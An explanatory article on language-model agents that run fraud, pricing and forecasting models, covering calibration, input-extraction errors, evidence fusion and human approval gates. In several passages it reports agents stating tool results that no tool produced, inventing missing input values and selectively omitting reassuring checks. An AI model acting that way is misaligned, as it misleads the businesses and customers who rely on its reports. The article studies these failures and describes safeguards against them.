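# Language-model agents that run predictive models: the risks of delegating fraud, pricing and forecasting decisions

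## What predictive models and language-model agents each do, and how they are joined

A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning model, trained on past records, that outputs a number or a class for a new case, such as a fraud score for a card payment, a price for a used car or a forecast of next month's demand. Banks, retailers and manufacturers have relied on such models for decades. Some companies now use an agent to run these models. An agent is a large language model that chooses steps, calls software tools and uses their results to reach or carry out a decision. It might read a customer's email, pick out the relevant figures, run the predictive model on them, and quote a price or block a card.

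An agent that runs a predictive model may not do better than the model alone. The agent can use information the model has no column for, such as a letter explaining an odd purchase. But it can also give the model the wrong figures or replace a good prediction with a worse one.

### From a row of features to a score

A bank that wants to catch fraudulent card payments describes each payment with a row of features, the model's input values, such as the amount, the hour and whether the customer has paid this merchant before. A common choice for data like this is a gradient-boosted classifier, which is a sum of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no splits on the features, ending in a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. To score a payment, the software runs the row through every tree, adds up the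 numbers and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, the total starts at −4.0 because fraud is rare. For a $900 payment at 3 a.m., one tree adds 1.1 for the amount and the hour, another adds 0.9 because the merchant is new to the customer, and another subtracts 0.4 because the customer's phone is in the same city. The total is then −2.4, which the standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^2.4), turns into a score of 0.083. Real models sum dozens or thousands of trees in the same way.

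The bank then needs a threshold, the score above which it blocks a payment. Suppose it handles 10,000 payments in a day and 100 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. At the chosen threshold, the model catches 80 of the frauds and also flags 2% of the 9,900 honest payments. Those 198 honest payments are false positives, and in each case a customer's card is declined. So the bank blocks 278 payments, of which 29% are fraudulent. If the base rate drops to 0.1% and everything else, including the model, stays the same, the model catches 8 frauds and flags about 200 honest payments. Only about 4% of the blocked payments are then fraudulent.

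Suppose also that the 278 blocked payments all scored around 0.9. Reading that score as a 90% chance of fraud would be badly wrong, since only 29% of the payments were fraudulent. A score is a calibrated probability only if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 5% of the cases given a score of 0.05 turn out positive. A classifier can rank payments very well without being calibrated, but calibration matters a good deal when an agent weighs the score against other evidence.

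The usual measure for models that predict an amount is mean absolute error, the average size of their misses. Say the bank also predicts that it will recover $100, $250 and $400 from three confirmed frauds, and it actually recovers $120, $240 and $370. The misses are $20, $10 and $30, so the mean absolute error is $20. This measure ignores the direction of each miss, so a model that always predicts too high can have the same error as one that is too high and too low equally often.

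*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested whether a language model could replace a classifier by reading the table directly. Claude Opus 4.6 received the training and test rows in one prompt, without tools, and its answers were compared with those of eight classical classifiers. Across 11 datasets, it closed about 42% of the gap between always guessing the most common class and the best classical method. The number of columns caused the poor performance. When 31 datasets were re-expressed in more and more columns, the language model was the only method whose accuracy fell, and from about 16 columns it did no better than guessing the most common class on most of the datasets. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference.

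That result covers essentially one model, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since. An agent that can run code might also train a classifier for itself, but it would then be using a predictive model.

### From a request to a tool call

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it makes it an agent. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the agent takes in an observation, retrieves what it needs from memory and proposes an action. A checker then validates the proposal, the software executes it, and the outcome feeds into the next round. Most proposed actions are tool calls, which are structured requests to a program that returns a result. Each tool has a schema, a list of the fields it accepts and their types, so the software can reject a malformed request before running anything.

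*Build AI agents with local pre-trained machine learning models*, an IBM tutorial by Swain, shows how an agent can use a predictive model. Swain trains a used-car price model on invented data and gives it to the agent as a tool. The model needs kilometres driven and engine size in cubic centimetres. If a user writes that the car has done 25,000 miles and has a 1.5-litre engine, the agent converts both figures and sends the tool `{"km_run": 40234, "engine_size": 1500}`. The tool runs the model and returns a line of text with a price. That price should be near 986,000 rupees if the model has learned the formula used to generate the data. The agent passes the price on to the user, and its instructions forbid it to estimate one itself.

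Chen and Bibi (2026), in *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)*, gave this pattern a name and a notation. Let z be everything the agent has in front of it: a call transcript, research notes, the customer's message. The agent first extracts features from it,

x = φ(z),

where a schema holds the extraction φ to the right fields and types. The predictive model, with its parameters fixed by earlier training, returns

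ŷ = f(x).

The agent then reasons about ŷ in the light of z and writes its answer from the two together.

Anyone with held-out records can measure the accuracy of f, but f is only the middle step. The language model prepares the inputs through φ and reasons from the output of f to the final answer. High accuracy in f carries over to that answer only if φ produces inputs like those f was trained on and the final reasoning doesn't make the answer worse.

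Chen and Bibi contrast their pattern with older ways of joining predictive models and language models. In a fixed pipeline, the predictive model runs on every case and a language model, if there is one, only words the result. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, publishes a fraud design of this kind with no agent, in which a small program sends each card transaction to two models for scoring. A separate AWS design for insurance claims includes a language model that talks to the customer and collects the details. The workflow, rather than the language model, triggers the fraud model, and a human takes over with the score on screen.

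In a voting ensemble, the predictive model and the language model each answer the question, and a rule such as a vote or a weighted average combines their answers. With retrieval, the predictive model helps select the documents that the language model reads, so it affects the answer only indirectly. In the tool pattern, the language-model agent decides whether and when to call the predictive model and how to interpret the number it returns.

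Chen and Bibi consider that freedom the main advantage. But it also means that a bank using an agent has to check that every payment got a score and that the same row always gets the same score, whereas a bank with a fixed pipeline already knows this.

In August 2025, Amazon engineers Banerjee and Gallitelli published an example of a trained statistical model registered as an agent's tool, though Chen and Bibi write that they found none. *Enhance AI agents using predictive ML models with Amazon SageMaker AI* describes a gradient-boosted demand model trained on synthetic sales data and a language model that uses the tool's description to determine when a request calls for it. Chen and Bibi's contribution is therefore the formal description and a working system with some quantitative results.

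### PitchCraft, a pricing system built this way

PitchCraft, which Chen and Bibi built for their own agency, Legacy AI, turns the recording of a sales call into a priced proposal. Two agents, both running on Google's Gemini, work in sequence. The research agent reads the transcript, looks up the prospect's annual revenue and background on the web, and has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how severe the client's problem is and how complex the integration will be. It passes the results on in a fixed format, along with the source of the revenue figure and a confidence rating for that figure. The drafting agent turns this material into six features (the two ratings, the revenue, the expected duration, the project phase and the type of technology), calls the pricing model, reasons about the price it returns, and writes the proposal. Its output has separate fields for the total price and the justification.

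The pricing model uses XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, with 50 shallow trees. Chen and Bibi trained and tested it on 70 records. Forty came from real deals, and a language model generated the other 30 from the statistics of the real ones. They reviewed each generated record by hand and edited or regenerated any whose price looked implausible to them. They held back 14 of the 70 records for testing and rightly kept all the phases of any one client on the same side of the split.

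On those 14 records the model reached an R² of 0.807, meaning its squared errors added up to about a fifth of those from predicting the average price every time. The mean absolute error was $3,688, or 22.6% of the average price of $16,309. Cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn, gave a similar R² of 0.816.

This is a respectable result for so little data, but it comes from only 14 records, and the paper does not report how many of them were real deals. Ridge regression, a plain linear method, scored 0.782 on the same 14, only slightly worse, although it did much worse in cross-validation. PitchCraft predicts the price in the agency's records, and nothing in the data shows whether the client accepted that price or would have paid more. An accurate model would therefore reproduce the agency's past pricing, whether or not that pricing was good.

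Chen and Bibi argue that an error of 22.6% is commercially acceptable because the agent does not simply copy the model's prediction. In their example, the model predicts $16,200 and the agent recommends $18,000 because the client has $5 million in revenue and a severe problem. But the pricing model had already used both revenue and severity to arrive at $16,200, so the agent seems to be charging for them twice.

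The $18,000 may have been the better price, but the paper can't settle this because it tests the pricing model and not whether the agent's adjustments help. The other results that Chen and Bibi report for the deployed system are mostly about speed. Proposals that used to take more than three hours now take under ten minutes. A company could get most of this benefit without letting the agent change the model's price.

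### Four powers an agent may hold

Arrangements described as "using a model as a tool" differ a lot in risk, so it helps to split the agent's role into four powers that a company can grant or withhold separately.

An agent may choose whether to call the predictive model. If it skips a call it should have made, the predictive model's records will not show the mistake, because there is no prediction to record. *TopBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about tables, describes a language model that often treated a question needing a prediction as a lookup or a simple aggregate. The same language model used machine-learning libraries far more often once the prompt made the intent clear, so it had the skill but had misread the question.

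The agent may supply the model's inputs. A misread unit is enough to make the model price the wrong car, and some inputs are judgements. In PitchCraft, a language model assigns the integration rating, and raising it from 3 to 4 raises the predicted price of a typical project from about $8,100 to about $11,200. That increase is nearly as large as the pricing model's average error.

The agent may change the model's output. We call it deference if the agent adopts the output as its own answer, and an override if its final decision differs from the output. An adjustment is a change to a predicted number, such as raising $16,200 to $18,000.

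An agent may also act. Xu ranks actions by how reversible they are, from read-only queries to payments, and recommends extra checks or human confirmation for those that are hardest to reverse. A tutorial from the software company Pulumi, *From 'Works on My Machine' to Production-Ready*, shows how little it takes to give an agent the power to act. Its fraud agent has three tools, which fetch the customer's profile, fetch recent transactions and block the credit card. None of them is a predictive model, so the language model judges the payment by itself. Instead of acting, an agent can escalate the case, which means passing it to a human to decide.

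### What suppliers let agents do

The agent in IBM's tutorial controls the tool's inputs and almost nothing else. Once it has both values, it must call the tool and report the price the tool returns.

Amazon's documents vary in how much human approval they describe. Banerjee and Gallitelli suggest that an agent could "automatically update" a company's planning and sales systems with its demand predictions, and they don't mention anyone approving the update. AWS has also demonstrated three retail agents that research competitors, analyse demand and decide on a price. Amazon is more cautious in the product it sells for this kind of work, Amazon Connect Decisions, a supply-chain planning service that AWS (2026) released on 28 April. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Decisions FAQs*, the service's agents select among forecasting models for each product, blend the results with figures from customers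 and sales teams, track the mean absolute error, and learn from planners' changes. A person then reviews and approves a recommendation before the agents carry it out in the company's own systems, according to AWS's *Supply Intelligence* page. Customers can run back-tests on their own history, but the FAQ gives no accuracy figures.

Anthropic published a blueprint for retail agents on 2 September 2026. *Building commerce agents with Claude* introduces a merchant agent that recommends prices and promotions from a store's sales history but cannot put them into effect. According to Anthropic's *Commerce agent* guide, every price change the agent proposes is staged on a preview card until somebody approves it with a button or prompt outside the conversation. Typing an approval in the chat has no effect. The software checks limits such as the maximum price move when the agent stages the change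 and again when the change takes effect.

Shazal and Koen (2026) argue in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* that these limits should be in code because a rule that exists only in the prompt can fail after one malicious input or one unlucky output. They also advise building an agent's tools on top of the systems a company already runs, so a retailer with a predictive pricing model could connect it to an agent. The guide doesn't require such a model.

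Shazal and Koen allow "a person or a policy" to apply a staged change, and a policy can be an automatic rule. Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* page describes the code as a reference implementation, not a supported product, so a retailer that copies it is responsible for the result and can alter the safeguards. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, cite blueprints like this as a reason to study pricing agents now.

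It is hard to say how many companies have gone further than a demonstration. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator. Citing the *Financial Times*, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that 80% of responding firms had deployed agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and their answers were self-reported.

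The numbers are lower among anti-fraud professionals. Retail Banker International reports that 8% of respondents to a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) said their organisations use agentic AI against fraud, while another 31% expected to by 2028. ACFE sent the questionnaire for its *Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) to 77,392 members, and *Why deepfakes are scaling faster than defenses* reports 713 responses. The response rate was therefore under 1%, and people interested in new technology may well have been more likely to answer.

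Across industries, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of deployed agents run for fewer than ten steps before a human intervenes, and that 16 of 20 systems studied in depth follow a workflow their developers set in advance. Most agents in use therefore seem to have fairly little autonomy. These figures do not separate agents that call a predictive model from those that summarise documents or answer customers' questions.

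## Calling the right model with the right inputs

Before a predictive model returns a number, an agent has to recognise that the question calls for a prediction, choose the right model and version, judge whether the case resembles the model's training records, fill in the features and send the request. Most mistakes at these steps don't stop the program from running, so the software usually doesn't log an error.

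### Whether to call a model, and which one

When an agent skips a call to a predictive model, the model's log has no entry for it. To find payments that a bank's agent approved without calling the fraud model, someone has to check the list of decisions against the list of calls for any that have no score. The agent's explanation is little help, since it may include a score that no model produced.

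Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested thirteen agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the language model, agents reported a tool's result without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the program around them caused much of the problem. When a model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same message, the program accepted the answer and dropped the request. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this program and in 93.5% with its native calling format. A company can avoid the problem by copying each score into its records from the tool's log instead of the agent's text.

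Agents also make calls they don't need. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate of tool overuse as the share of all questions that a model can answer correctly without tools but calls a tool on anyway. On a set of school maths problems, the rate for two small models was 66% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 30% (Mistral 7B). Training on worked examples that explain when a tool is necessary cut these rates to 38% and 16%. Extra calls can also lower accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on harder maths fell from 73% to 54.5% once it had tools. *SMART* also reports larger models skipping calls they needed.

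Failing to call a fraud or pricing model when it is needed is usually a worse mistake than calling it unnecessarily. PitchCraft's pricing model returns a price in under a tenth of a second, so an unnecessary call does little harm unless the agent then uses a price that doesn't apply.

Many companies have more than one model to choose from. A bank might run separate fraud models for card payments and transfers, with last year's version of each still online. An agent that calls the wrong model still gets a normal-looking score. A reviewer can find the mistake in the log only if each entry records the model's name and version and the reviewer knows which model the case required.

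The closest measurement of this step comes from medicine. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on 118 tasks that described a clinical question without naming the calculator that answers it. The agent had to pick the right calculators, fetch the patient's data from a hospital database and work out the results. These calculators are published scoring rules, not trained models, but the agent's job is much the same.

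Claude Opus 4.5 did best, on average selecting 67% of the required calculators, retrieving 71% of the required inputs and getting 34% of the results right. The last figure is low partly because one wrong input can make a result wrong. If an agent gets each input right 71% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three inputs of a three-input calculator right only 36% of the time. Most of the models also rarely used the tool that would have done the arithmetic for them. GPT-5, for example, ran code 0.06 times per task. Stronger models have come out since and may well do better.

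Even the right model can receive a case it has no basis for scoring. PitchCraft's records cover clients with annual revenues from $100,000 to $250 million. Its trees have no splits above that range, so the model treats a client with $2 billion in revenue like the largest one it has seen, and the price looks ordinary in the log. *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested agents on 157 imaging and biomedical tools and included requests that no tool could serve. Of these, every agent struggled most with requests where a tool did the right task but could not handle the given input.

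### The right type and the wrong value

If PitchCraft's revenue field requires a number, a schema check rejects the text "about 200 million". But company accounts often state figures in thousands, so an agent that reads 200,000 in the accounts of a client with $200 million in revenue may send `200000`. The schema check accepts this value because it is a number. A check against the training range also accepts it, because $200,000 and $200 million both lie inside that range. To catch the error, the software needs other evidence of the client's revenue.

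An agent can also give a model a figure from a company with a similar name, or last year's revenue instead of this year's. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings, lists wrong units, wrong periods and wrong companies among its error types. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) describes similar mistakes with patient notes, along with calculations that go ahead without a required input. In each case the log shows a valid call and a normal result. A stale figure is especially hard to spot because it was once correct, and only a date stored beside it would reveal the error.

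An input can be accurate and still be wrong for the model. Suppose the fraud model was trained on the number of payments a customer made in the previous 30 days, but the agent supplies the number on the current statement. Early in the statement period, the agent's count will be far too low, and a regular customer will look like someone who rarely uses the card. Engineers call this mismatch training-serving skew. The bank can't detect it from the log of a single call, so it has to compute the feature both ways for the same past payments and compare the results.

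Gurram tested how much damage one valid but false value does by altering an argument in the agent's first call, for example replacing London with Manchester, and letting the agent continue. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among the 376 pairs in which the altered run's calls passed validation, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. When three language models graded all 1,085 pairs, the measured increase was only 2.5 percentage points. The models compared answers with a task description that didn't contain the correct values, so a company that has a language model review its agent's answers this way could miss most of these errors.

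Choosing the wrong tool seems to do less harm than giving a tool false inputs. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), false argument values usually cut task success by more than 12%, compared with less than 8% for a wrong choice of tool. Agents often noticed and corrected a wrong choice. Larger models handled empty arguments much better than smaller models did, but handled false ones hardly any better.

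### What one point on a rating does to a price

Some inputs, such as PitchCraft's integration rating, have no true value that anyone could look up. The pricing model depends heavily on this rating. When Chen and Bibi removed it, cross-validated R² fell from 0.816 to 0.599 and the mean absolute error rose from $3,898 to $4,920. They also varied the rating alone for a typical eight-week project for a client with $1 million in revenue.

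| Integration rating | Predicted price (approx.) | Change from one point lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,900 | – |
| 2 | $6,500 | +$1,600 |
| 3 | $8,100 | +$1,600 |
| 4 | $11,200 | +$3,100 |
| 5 | $14,800 | +$3,600 |

A one-point disagreement therefore moves the price by $1,600 to $3,600, or 43% to 98% of the pricing model's $3,688 mean error on its test records. The two amounts shouldn't simply be added, because the test error already reflects any inconsistency in the recorded ratings. But if the agent rates new projects by a different standard from the one used for those records, the test error no longer applies to the system in use. Chen and Bibi acknowledge that the ratings could vary between runs but give no figure for the variation.

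The paper doesn't explain why the prices for ratings of 1 and 2 differ by $1,600. They should be the same, because none of the 70 records has a rating below 2 and trees of this kind split only between values that occur in their training data.

### Invented and unstable values

Agents are good at copying values that the user has stated and much worse at leaving unstated values blank. Tzanis and Klontzas ran nine open-weight language models, each with and without extended reasoning. The most accurate setting filled in 97.2% of the values that users had stated. Yet 5.5% to 19.7% of calls, depending on the setting, contained at least one invented value, most often an option or file path that the user had never mentioned. When the user left out a required value, in 174 further requests, agents invented it up to 62.1% of the time, and even the most accurate setting did so 27.6% of the time. Some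 agents also made no call for up to 36.5% of complete requests. All of these models fit on one graphics card, so the leading commercial models may do better.

Commercial models also have trouble with missing inputs, according to *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single flaw that should make the agent refuse or ask a question. An agent passes only if it acts on the sound task and holds back on the flawed one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

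The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Scores varied widely by type of flaw. The best score was 96.7% when the available tools could not do the job, 69.4% when a parameter was missing, and only 40.0% when evidence conflicted, such as when a registry listed a file dated 2024 as 2025. The last result is worrying for predictive models because a stale figure or the wrong company's figure would often appear to the agent as two sources that disagree.

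Extracted values can also change from one run to the next. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, extract measurements and experimental conditions from 18 papers five times each. The models got 76.4% of the values right every time, 4.4% wrong every time, and the other 19.2% right in some runs and wrong in others. For the three leading models, 87.7% were right every time. Almost all the problems were with the context. The models found the two main numerical constants at least 99% of the time but identified the type of sample in only 80.7% of cases.

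Medical notes show a similar pattern. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) traced 80 errors to extracting information from the notes and 66 to the calculating tool. The extraction errors clustered where the language model had to interpret the note, such as by inferring high cholesterol from an atorvastatin prescription.

A language model can give different answers to identical inputs even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of detecting personal details in medical records, one setup's false alarms ranged from 310 to 329 across five runs under these conditions.

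A language model can have a high reliability coefficient and still give different values on repeated runs. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three models score 996 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. A GPT model had a single-run reliability coefficient of 0.935, but its runs agreed exactly only 36% of the time. The coefficient is high when the differences between runs are small compared with the differences between answers. A small difference in an input can still change a tree-based model's prediction if it moves the value across a split.

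Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to read about 10,000 baseball fans' comments and predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the day. Three runs gave the same rating 87% of the time and almost never differed by more than a point. But the predictions were on average about one point too low, partly because fans who enjoyed themselves still wrote about the queues and the parking. If PitchCraft's ratings were consistently one point too low, it would price a typical project with a true rating of 4 at $8,100 instead of $11,200.

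### Remedies compared

For factual fields, the best remedy is to have the agent supply only a customer number, which a fixed query uses to read the revenue or payment history from the company's database. The query should be fixed because agents that write their own make mistakes, as the 71% retrieval rate in Zhu and colleagues' test suggests. The agent can still pick the wrong customer, and then every field will be wrong but consistent with the others.

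When a value exists only in a message or document, the software can restrict the agent to values that appear there. Tzanis and Klontzas built agents that choose each argument from a list of candidates taken from the request and the tool's schema, and that ask the user when a required value is missing. None of the agents' 10,888 calls contained an invented value, and the agents handled 86% to 94% of the incomplete requests correctly. They still made wrong choices, such as filling in a missing value with another number from the request.

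Recording provenance means storing where each value came from, ideally with its date and the passage that supports it. *LabFactory* (2026) describes a clinical system in which the language model extracts each input together with its evidence. The system then checks units and plausibility, and sends inconsistent inputs back to be extracted again. PitchCraft stores a source and confidence rating with a client's revenue, but the pricing model doesn't use them as features, so a guess and an audited figure of the same amount give the same predicted price. The system therefore also needs a rule that acts on the record, for example by sending low-confidence revenues to a person.

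Range checks take little compute and catch gross errors. The simplest compares each feature with its minimum and maximum in the training data. It misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a three-week project for a very large client with the highest integration rating. Measuring the distance to the nearest training records can catch these combinations. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a chemistry library, offers both methods among its 11 checks of this kind. Neither method would catch the client whose $200 million became $200,000 if the training records contain similar projects for small clients.

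Extracting a value several times and taking the majority answer helps with random errors. If five independent runs are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But on a hard field where each run is right only 30% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 16%. Voting also can't correct the 4.4% of values that Romanov and colleagues' models always got wrong, or a steady bias like the one in the baseball ratings. Disagreement between runs is still a useful reason to send a case to a person.

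A company can address consistent bias in the agent's inputs by retraining the predictive model on them. It runs the agent over past cases and fits the model to the agent's ratings and the known outcomes. If the agent tends to give a 3 to projects that deserve a 4, the model learns which outcomes usually follow a 3 from this agent. This should work better than adding a point to every rating, because the bias may differ between high and low ratings. Hong and colleagues found that predictions were 1.6 points too low for fans who gave a 7 or 8, and 1.2 points too high for those who gave 2 or less.

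Retraining cannot restore information that the agent failed to extract. The company would also have to retrain after each upgrade of the language model, because the new one may rate differently. It must also hide the outcome of past deals from the agent. A transcript of an old sales call may mention the price, which could influence the agent's rating. The retrained model would then look more accurate in testing than it is on new deals.

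A system can refuse to score a case if an input is missing or the case is too unusual. *COMPASS* (2026), a decision system for high-performance computing, measures how far a new case lies from its training samples. If the case is less familiar than 99% of past examples, it returns "unsupported" instead of a prediction. Between 95% and 99%, it gives the prediction with a warning.

A rule like this belongs in the software around the predictive model, because agents don't reliably hold back on their own. It also creates work for people, who have to handle the cases the system turns away. If a bank that handles 10,000 payments a day refused to score the most unusual 1%, its staff would have 100 extra payments to review every day, most of them probably legitimate.

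## Combining the model's number with other evidence

Suppose an agent has called the right fraud model with the right inputs, and the model returns a score of 0.5 for a $500 payment. The agent has also noticed something suspicious in the customer's account. Agents usually decide such cases by reasoning in prose. A short calculation using probability theory gives an answer to compare with the agent's decision.

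### Turning a score into a probability

A fraud score of 0.5 often means a probability of fraud far below 50%. When only 1% of payments are fraudulent, a classifier can be 99% accurate by labeling every payment legitimate. To prevent this, engineers often give each fraud extra weight in training or discard most of the legitimate payments, and both methods can inflate the scores.

Take 1,000 past payments with identical features, of which 20 were fraudulent and 980 honest. A model trained on them as they stand should learn a probability of 2%. If each fraud counts 49 times, the 20 frauds weigh as much as the 980 honest payments, and the model learns a score of 0.5. A weight of w multiplies the odds of fraud, p/(1 − p), by w. Undoing it takes one division:

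true odds ≈ score odds / w.

A score of 0.5 has odds of 1. Dividing by 49 gives odds of 0.0204, which is a probability of 2%. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, and dividing by 49 gives a probability of about 16%. Keeping only one honest payment in 49 has the same effect as the weight, so the same division applies.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proved the rule for any change in the base rate. The proof assumes that only the proportion of frauds has changed, and that frauds and honest payments each look the same as before. A bank can therefore use the same correction when fraud becomes rarer after training. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the odds of fraud for every payment fall to about a tenth of their previous value.

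Real models don't always follow the rule. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) measured expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) for two kinds of tree model on five datasets. Weighting the rare class raised the gap only from 0.052 to 0.058. Discarding common cases until the classes were equal in size raised it to 0.186, partly because this left very few training records for the most unbalanced dataset. Flexible trees may separate the training cases so cleanly that the weights hardly change their predictions. Dividing such a model's odds by w would make its probabilities far too low.

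So a bank should check the scores on held-out payments with the natural rate of fraud and, if necessary, use those payments to fit a correction. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. In one of Liu's comparisons, Platt scaling cut the gap from 0.061 to 0.021 and barely affected how well the model ranked cases. But Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn that the S-curve may not fit after engineers have discarded some of the common cases. They consider Platt scaling appropriate only if it would also have worked for a model trained on all the data. XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* simply advises leaving the data unbalanced if the probabilities matter.

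### The probability at which blocking pays

Let c be the cost of blocking an honest payment and L the loss from missing a fraud. If the probability of fraud is p, blocking costs (1 − p)c on average and letting the payment through costs pL. The two are equal at the threshold

p* = c/(c + L).

With c = $25 and L = $500, the threshold is 25/525, or 4.8%, so the bank should let the payment through at 2%. For a $50 payment with the same false-alarm cost, the threshold rises to 33%, so using one threshold for all payments wastes money.

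Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2013), in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk*, used a slightly different rule. They assumed that the bank has to contact the cardholder after every alert, including correct ones, so the threshold is c/L, which would be 5% in this example.

The researchers tested the cost rule on 125,000 real card payments from late 2012, counting €2.50 for each alert. The 600 frauds among them would have cost €148,562 without detection. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reduced the total cost to €47,669 when it flagged every payment with a score above 0.5. The researchers had trained it on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, so its scores were too high, and using them with the cost rule gave very poor results. After the researchers corrected the scores for the true rate of fraud, the cost fell to about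 €36,600. This version caught almost a quarter fewer frauds than one with a single tuned threshold, but it caught the expensive ones.

### Evidence the model has already used

Now suppose the agent finds that somebody added a new delivery address to the customer's account an hour before the payment. Among 1,000 past payments that the model rated 2% likely to be fraudulent, such a change preceded 10 of the 20 frauds and 49 of the 980 honest payments. A new address is therefore ten times as likely before a fraud (50%) as before an honest payment (5%). Of the 59 payments with a new address, 10 were fraudulent, so the probability of fraud is now 16.9%.

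Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. Let x be the features the model used and e the new evidence. Then

new odds = model odds × P(e | fraud, x) / P(e | honest, x).

The odds of fraud rise from the model's 0.0204 to 0.204, which is a probability of 16.9%. This is well above the 4.8% threshold, so the agent should block the payment. Letting it through would cost about $85 on average, compared with about $21 for blocking it.

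But the model may already have a feature for the time since the last address change. In that case, the 2% already reflects the new address, and the other features must have kept the probability low. Every payment with these features has a recent address change, whether it is honest or fraudulent, so the ratio in the formula is 1. The right figure is still 2%, and blocking the payment is a mistake because it costs $24.50 on average, compared with $10 for letting it through.

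Partial overlap is probably more common. The model might have no address feature but have one for whether the payment came from a new device, and thieves who take over an account often change both the address and the device. The right ratio then usually lies between 1 and 10. In this example any ratio above 2.45 justifies a block, so the agent can overstate the evidence considerably and still decide correctly. With a weaker clue or a smaller payment, the same error would matter more.

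The ratio therefore has to come from payments with similar model scores. A ratio calculated from all payments will usually be too high, because the score already reflects some of the same information as the new evidence. An agent can also inflate the ratio by reporting selectively, for example if it runs ten checks and leaves out the nine with reassuring results.

The agent makes the same error in Chen and Bibi's PitchCraft example when it raises the price from $16,200 to $18,000. For a typical project, raising the severity rating from 3 to 4 increases the predicted price from about $8,100 to $10,800, and a rating of 5 increases it to $13,500. Each step adds about $2,700, which is more than the $1,800 the agent adds.

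An increase could still be justified if the model priced too low in this range, but on the 14 test records its prices were slightly too high in the middle of the range and too low at the top. Since $16,200 is almost exactly the average price in the data, any correction for this bias should probably have been downwards. The agent would have had a better reason to raise the price if it had cited evidence outside the six features, such as a rival's bid.

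Some language models handle overlapping evidence very well when they know how it overlaps. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact to four models. Two sources made three reports each, and each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much the reports from each source shared errors, from independent reports to exact copies, and the prompt included every figure needed to calculate the right answer.

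Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted dependent reports almost exactly right. At one intermediate level of dependence, three agreeing reports from a source were worth 1.702 independent reports, and the two models weighted them at 1.700 and 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5, running without extended reasoning, gave dependent reports too much weight at every level of dependence, and treated three exact copies as about 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting probability.

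Telling a language model to count each source only once could make its answers worse. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction and discarded good evidence, which raised their mean squared distance from the right answer by 0.044. The instruction made Haiku's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copied. A general warning against double counting is therefore a poor substitute for a list of the predictive model's features. The tool could return that list with every prediction, which would at least let the agent check whether the predictive model has already used a fact.

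### How much weight a second forecast deserves

When the prediction is an amount, such as next month's demand, the agent may come up with a forecast of its own. The company then has to decide how to weight it against the model's. Let the model's errors have standard deviation σ₁, the agent's σ₂, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Assume that neither forecast is consistently too high or too low. If the agent's forecast gets weight k and the model's gets 1 − k, the variance of the combined error is

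V(k) = (1 − k)²σ₁² + k²σ₂² + 2k(1 − k)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the slope of V to zero gives the best weight:

k* = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Bates and Granger published this approach in 1969. The table applies it to a model with an error deviation of 10 and an agent with an error deviation of 14.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the agent | Error deviation at the best weight | Error deviation at equal weights |
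|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 29% | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 9.7 | 10.4 |
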